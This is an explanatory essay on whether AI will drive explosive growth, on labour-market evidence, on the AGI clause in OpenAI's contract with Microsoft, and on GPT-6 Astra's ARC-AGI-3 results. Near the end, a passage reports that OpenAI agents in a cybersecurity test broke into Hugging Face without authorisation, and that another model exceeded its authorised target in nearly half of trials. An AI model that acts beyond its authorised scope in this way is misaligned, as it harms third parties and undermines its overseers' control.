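Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Today the number of machines can double in a few years but the number of workers can't, so extra machines soon have nobody to run them. If AI can replace workers broadly, an economy can build its own labour force. The growth rate of the stock of machines is then roughly

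share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of goods a year, their owners reinvest 60% of that output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 20% a year. If the machines produce 80 cents of goods instead, it grows by 38%. Growth is fast but steady in both cases. It accelerates if the machines also do research that makes later machines more productive, which is the feedback that AI companies are hoping for.

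Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They think most are unlikely to be decisive, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be confident of it.

Other economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Aghion and Simon Bunel responded with an estimate of 0.7. These estimates don't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, because they concern AI that does some tasks over ten years, not AI that can replace workers in general. A more direct objection is that in Korinek and Suh's model, growth eventually stalls and wages collapse if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. The timing matters a great deal, because an economy could grow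 explosively for a decade before it ran short of minerals, and a decade of 30% annual growth would make it almost 14 times as large.

Each of these conclusions depends on one or two assumptions:

| Model | Decisive assumption | When the largest change comes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | How much cheaper the machine is, and whether new tasks appear | For output, well after cost parity; for the displaced workers, at cost parity |
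| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks are complements, and machines take over the last ones slowly | When machines take over the last weak links |
| Korinek and Suh | Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity | For wages, near or at the last task |
| Restrepo | AI can do all valuable work, and computing power keeps growing | As computing power becomes abundant |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace workers broadly, and people can build it quickly | When most human labour is replaceable |

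Korinek and Suh's model comes closest to the milestone view, partly because it assumes a step at human level, with machines going from useless at a task to exactly as good as a person. When Jones and Tonetti let machines improve gradually, the step disappears for every task except the last few.

### More code but little more software

The best test of weak links so far comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer at the same time one year earlier. These are the combined effects of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

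| Measure | Level after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product, because people still review the changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. In the kitchen example, unlimited designs at that elasticity would raise output by only 26% if nobody moved to fitting. This is close to the 30% rise in releases partly by luck, since software has more than two stages, but it shows how an enormous gain in one task can produce only a modest gain in the finished product.

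Users have gained even less. More new apps appeared from mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need time to find them.

The study would count anything else that changed from one year to the next as an effect of AI, although tests with ordinary coding tools suggest that this isn't a serious problem. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software directly, so the 30% comes from the two less autonomous kinds of tool. Mert Demirer told Eastwood that companies still use workflows from before AI, and suggested smaller teams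 and more people on the final stages. This would be like turning designers into fitters, and the formula implies that it could add more than further improvements in writing code.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

By 2025 nearly half of American workers were using AI, according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They looked for effects on employment in the records of ADP, a payroll company, for firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

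Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment in the more exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. This gap combines a fall of about 11% in the more exposed jobs with growth of about 10% in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Firms mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay did not adjust. Older workers in the same jobs show no comparable gap.

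The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where they use it mainly to assist with their own work. This fits the Turing Trap, though Brynjolfsson, who proposed the trap, also co-wrote this study. Young workers may be more vulnerable because they rely on knowledge from courses and manuals, which AI has also learned, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down.

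Economists dispute whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, because higher rates also discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. Their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also lists the evidence against their interpretation. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference between the two groups of jobs existed before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

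The findings of other studies also conflict. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since ChatGPT was released only on November 30 of that year. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several of the best-known studies combine a measure of each occupation's exposure with employment data, which shows correlation but not causation. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would be more direct, but growing firms may be more likely to adopt it, and their extra hiring would then look like an effect of AI.

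Even if AI caused the whole gap, its timing doesn't suggest a break at human parity. The best models overtook professionals on GDPval around the end of 2025. The gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, growing by an average of 0.47 percentage points a month after ChatGPT's release. Over the next eleven months it grew more slowly, by another four points, or 0.36 a month. The gap could still widen faster later, because employers may take a year or two to react to better models.

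## OpenAI's definition of AGI and its contract with Microsoft

In most of the economic models, little changes on the day a machine matches a person. A contract can still make that day matter by requiring a transfer of money or rights when a machine reaches a stated level. OpenAI had such a contract with Microsoft, which has invested about $13 billion in the company. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights once OpenAI built AGI, so someone had to be able to decide what counted as AGI.

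### What the charter's definition requires

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard well above human parity. A system that only matched professionals on every task would not qualify, nor would one that needed constant supervision.

The charter does not explain how to measure this. On GDPval, GPT-5.2's work beat the professional's in 50% of comparisons and lost in 29%. Whether that counts as outperforming depends on whether AI has to win more often than it loses, win nearly every time, or win at a lower total cost. "Most" is just as vague. If desk workers put in 40% of a country's working hours and earned 60% of its pay, AI that outperformed all of them and nobody else would have passed people at most work by pay, but not by hours.

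The answer also depends on which year's economy is used to value the work, and the charter doesn't specify one. Around 1800, roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed. Machines now do most of what those workers did so, autonomy aside, they already outperform humans at most of the economically valuable work of 1800. But farming has shrunk to about 1% of the American economy, because machines made food cheap and people moved to other jobs. If testers weight tasks by their current value, each task that AI makes cheap counts for less, and AI could take over work for decades without ever doing most of the work that counts at the time. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress avoids this by weighting tasks by their value in 2020.

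OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might meet this definition by doing well in exams.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment in the company, of $1 billion. To pay for computing power, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license a given technology, and that the licences would fund its work on AGI. Because the deal excluded AGI, OpenAI could take Microsoft's money and still promise that AGI would benefit everyone.

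The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's statement that AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft could have kept using existing models after a declaration but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. In November 2023 the board, which then had six members, dismissed Sam Altman, and most of its members left when he returned within days. A dispute over how Altman ran the company therefore changed who could end Microsoft's rights.

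Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Futurism summarises. Microsoft accepted it because it was far behind on AI in 2019. According to the same reporting, OpenAI executives discussed whether to declare AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Software developers earn roughly 2% of American wages, so such an agent would have fallen far short of the charter's definition.

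### From a profit test to fixed dates

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an unpublished financial test for AGI. The Information reported it in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The contract also used the charter's wording, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, and Futurism describes the profit test as a separate category called "sufficient AGI". Without the contract, it's unclear how the charter's wording and the profit test fitted together.

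Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes the figure plausible. California Insider reports that, in a January 2023 memo, Microsoft put its target return at $92 billion, growing by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. If the AGI test followed that target, the threshold was rising too, and four such increases would have taken it from $92 billion to about $191 billion.

Profits are easier to check than the charter's definition, but they don't measure human-level performance. Apple makes roughly $100 billion in profit a year, mostly by selling phones. A system that outperformed everyone at everything might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones. Under the test, OpenAI's systems also had only to be capable of generating the profits, so the companies could have ended up arguing over a forecast. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according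 to The Decoder.

In October 2025 the companies added a referee. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) both published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The announcement did not name the experts or the standard they would apply. It also reduced what depended on their decision, because Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032 even for models built after AGI. Here is how those terms compare with the ones that replaced them six months later:

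| | October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032; not exclusive |
| Where developers can buy access to OpenAI's models | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
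| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Not mentioned | Ended |

The panel could still have shifted billions of dollars between OpenAI and Microsoft by verifying AGI a year earlier or later. Slashdot puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, or $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales.

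On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the same terms, with payments continuing through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. They are very probably right about the payments and the licence, which now have fixed terms. It is less certain that the clause no longer applies to research methods, because the companies did not say what happened to Microsoft's rights to them.

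The amendment doesn't show that either company had stopped expecting AGI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes an ordinary commercial exchange: OpenAI gained the right to sell through Microsoft's competitors, and Microsoft stopped sharing revenue from the OpenAI products it resold. But both companies said they wanted more certainty, and a date provides that more easily than a panel does. OpenAI was also talking about AGI less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Altman's new statement of the company's principles focuses more on the present than the 2018 charter did.

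### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived

In September 2026, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra that he thinks "we're there". ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems, declined to call Astra AGI, even though it had just beaten the human baseline on ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differ because of how much the model could remember. With the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long sessions. The choice of harness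 affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at its lowest reasoning setting and 62.7% with the Standard harness at its highest.

The lower score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same interface. OpenAI's launch announcement lists Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the comparable figure for Astra is probably 62.7%. There is a good case for using the higher score to compare Astra with people, since a person playing a game doesn't forget everything they didn't write down. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

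ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity on this measure. The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so it is somewhat more demanding than the typical participant's performance, but much less demanding than the best participant's.

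Astra was far from cost parity with people. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Human participants received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or at most about $18 a game. The cost of that run would have paid people to play more than 1,000 games, many more than the test contains.

ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. It also defines AGI by the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, rather than by economic value.

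Brockman's claim was premature by the charter's definition. Astra completed only 20.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a freelancer, and OpenAI's launch results included no comparison with professionals on GDPval. The claim is easier to defend if AGI means being "generally smarter than humans", because Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

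The claim had very little effect. OpenAI's announcement did not declare AGI, and the company sold Astra to ordinary subscribers and through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue share. After the companies agreed on fixed dates, a declaration could no longer end the revenue share.

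A narrower threshold, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, did affect the launch of Astra. OpenAI had found that Astra met this level, so the version it released refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, such as writing code that proves a security flaw can be exploited. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring for misuse and planned to give people who defend computer systems wider access through a separate programme.

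### Why Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in May 2025 that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical consequences. They made the argument in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after some commentators called OpenAI's o3 model AGI.

They start with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it immediately affected the war. They argue that AGI will have neither property.

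They argue that nobody will be able to observe the arrival of AGI because every kind of definition fails. Some definitions, like the charter's, refer to AI's effects on the world. Those effects depend on how firms and governments use a system, so laboratories can't test for them and people can apply these definitions only in hindsight. Other definitions refer to what goes on inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe this directly, and a system may pass a behavioural test without having the quality being tested. Definitions based on test scores are easy to check, but they encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests and may be of little use elsewhere. Astra is good evidence for this part of the argument, since Brockman and ARC Prize saw the same results and disagreed about whether it was AGI.

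The next premise is that firms will adopt AI too slowly for the date of AGI to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to competition between countries. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and argued that a country gains more from using AI widely than from building it first. The premise of slow adoption is less secure, because AI may become worth buying much faster than the tractor did.

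They also deny that AGI would suddenly become dangerous, because people decide how much power to give an AI system, and businesses have strong reasons not to let it act without oversight. An incident in July 2026 weakens the claim that people decide how much power a system has. METR reported that OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised this, but the agents were skilled enough at hacking to do it anyway. In a test OpenAI then built from the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But the danger came from skill at hacking, which a system can have without being AGI.

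Their last premise concerns AI that improves itself. They point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition. Anthropic's experience supports this point, since its progress seems to have sped up before AI could match its researchers.

A declaration of AGI can matter even if nothing else changes, because people can attach consequences to it. When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, a declaration by OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to future models. Their conclusion that a declaration would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety is therefore too strong.

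### What a declared threshold can do

The best argument for a threshold holds even if there is no natural break at human level. The law needs an age at which people can vote and sign contracts. Nobody becomes an adult overnight at 18, but a slightly arbitrary age that everybody knows in advance works better than judging each person separately.

In its charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The pledge binds OpenAI before it knows whom keeping it will hurt. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, so the duty would begin while help was still useful.

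This trigger depends on a forecast, and forecasts disagree. In July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, about 25 months away, which would have put the trigger a month away. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, which would have put it decades away. Neither group used the charter's definition or predicted the success of a single project. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and has not publicly invoked the pledge.

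Thresholds can also focus preparation. A government could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits once AI completes an agreed share of a fixed set of paid projects, and settle the cost before large numbers of people need the money. The government could check that share each year, so the law avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which is that nobody could tell when such a project had succeeded.

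Finally, a threshold can help rivals coordinate. Suppose two companies would each pause to improve their safeguards if the other did, but neither will go first. They could agree to pause when an outside tester records a stated score, which both can check. Agreeing to pause when their models become dangerous won't help much, because each can deny that its own models are. The score can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as neither company can avoid the test or change it later.

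OpenAI's contract with Microsoft met few of these conditions. Its definition of AGI was vague, and for six years the body that would declare AGI was part of OpenAI, which would benefit from the declaration. The definition's failure is therefore weak evidence against thresholds in general. The cybersecurity threshold worked better because it concerned a specific ability and had a planned response, although OpenAI was again judging its own model.

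### Nadella's and Altman's alternatives

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of AI companies declaring for themselves that they have reached AGI. He said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. At that rate, output would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at the current rate of about 3%.

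A company couldn't reach this benchmark by training a model for a test. But the tasks AI still did poorly could hold growth down long after it had matched people at most others, and a boom could have causes other than AI. The benchmark also suited Microsoft, which at the time had rights that would last until AGI was reached.

Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before OpenAI signed an agreement that made its payments to Microsoft depend on it. The Decoder reports that he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead aim to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point. Until OpenAI defines that goal, others can't use it to decide when to act.

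His later remark that AGI "went whooshing by" implies that people may never agree on when it arrived. His test for superintelligence gives a clearer comparison, because it requires a system to do things like run a country better than any person assisted by AI. But the test would be hard to carry out, since a person and a machine can't separately govern the same country over the same four years, and voters are unlikely to elect a machine as an experiment.
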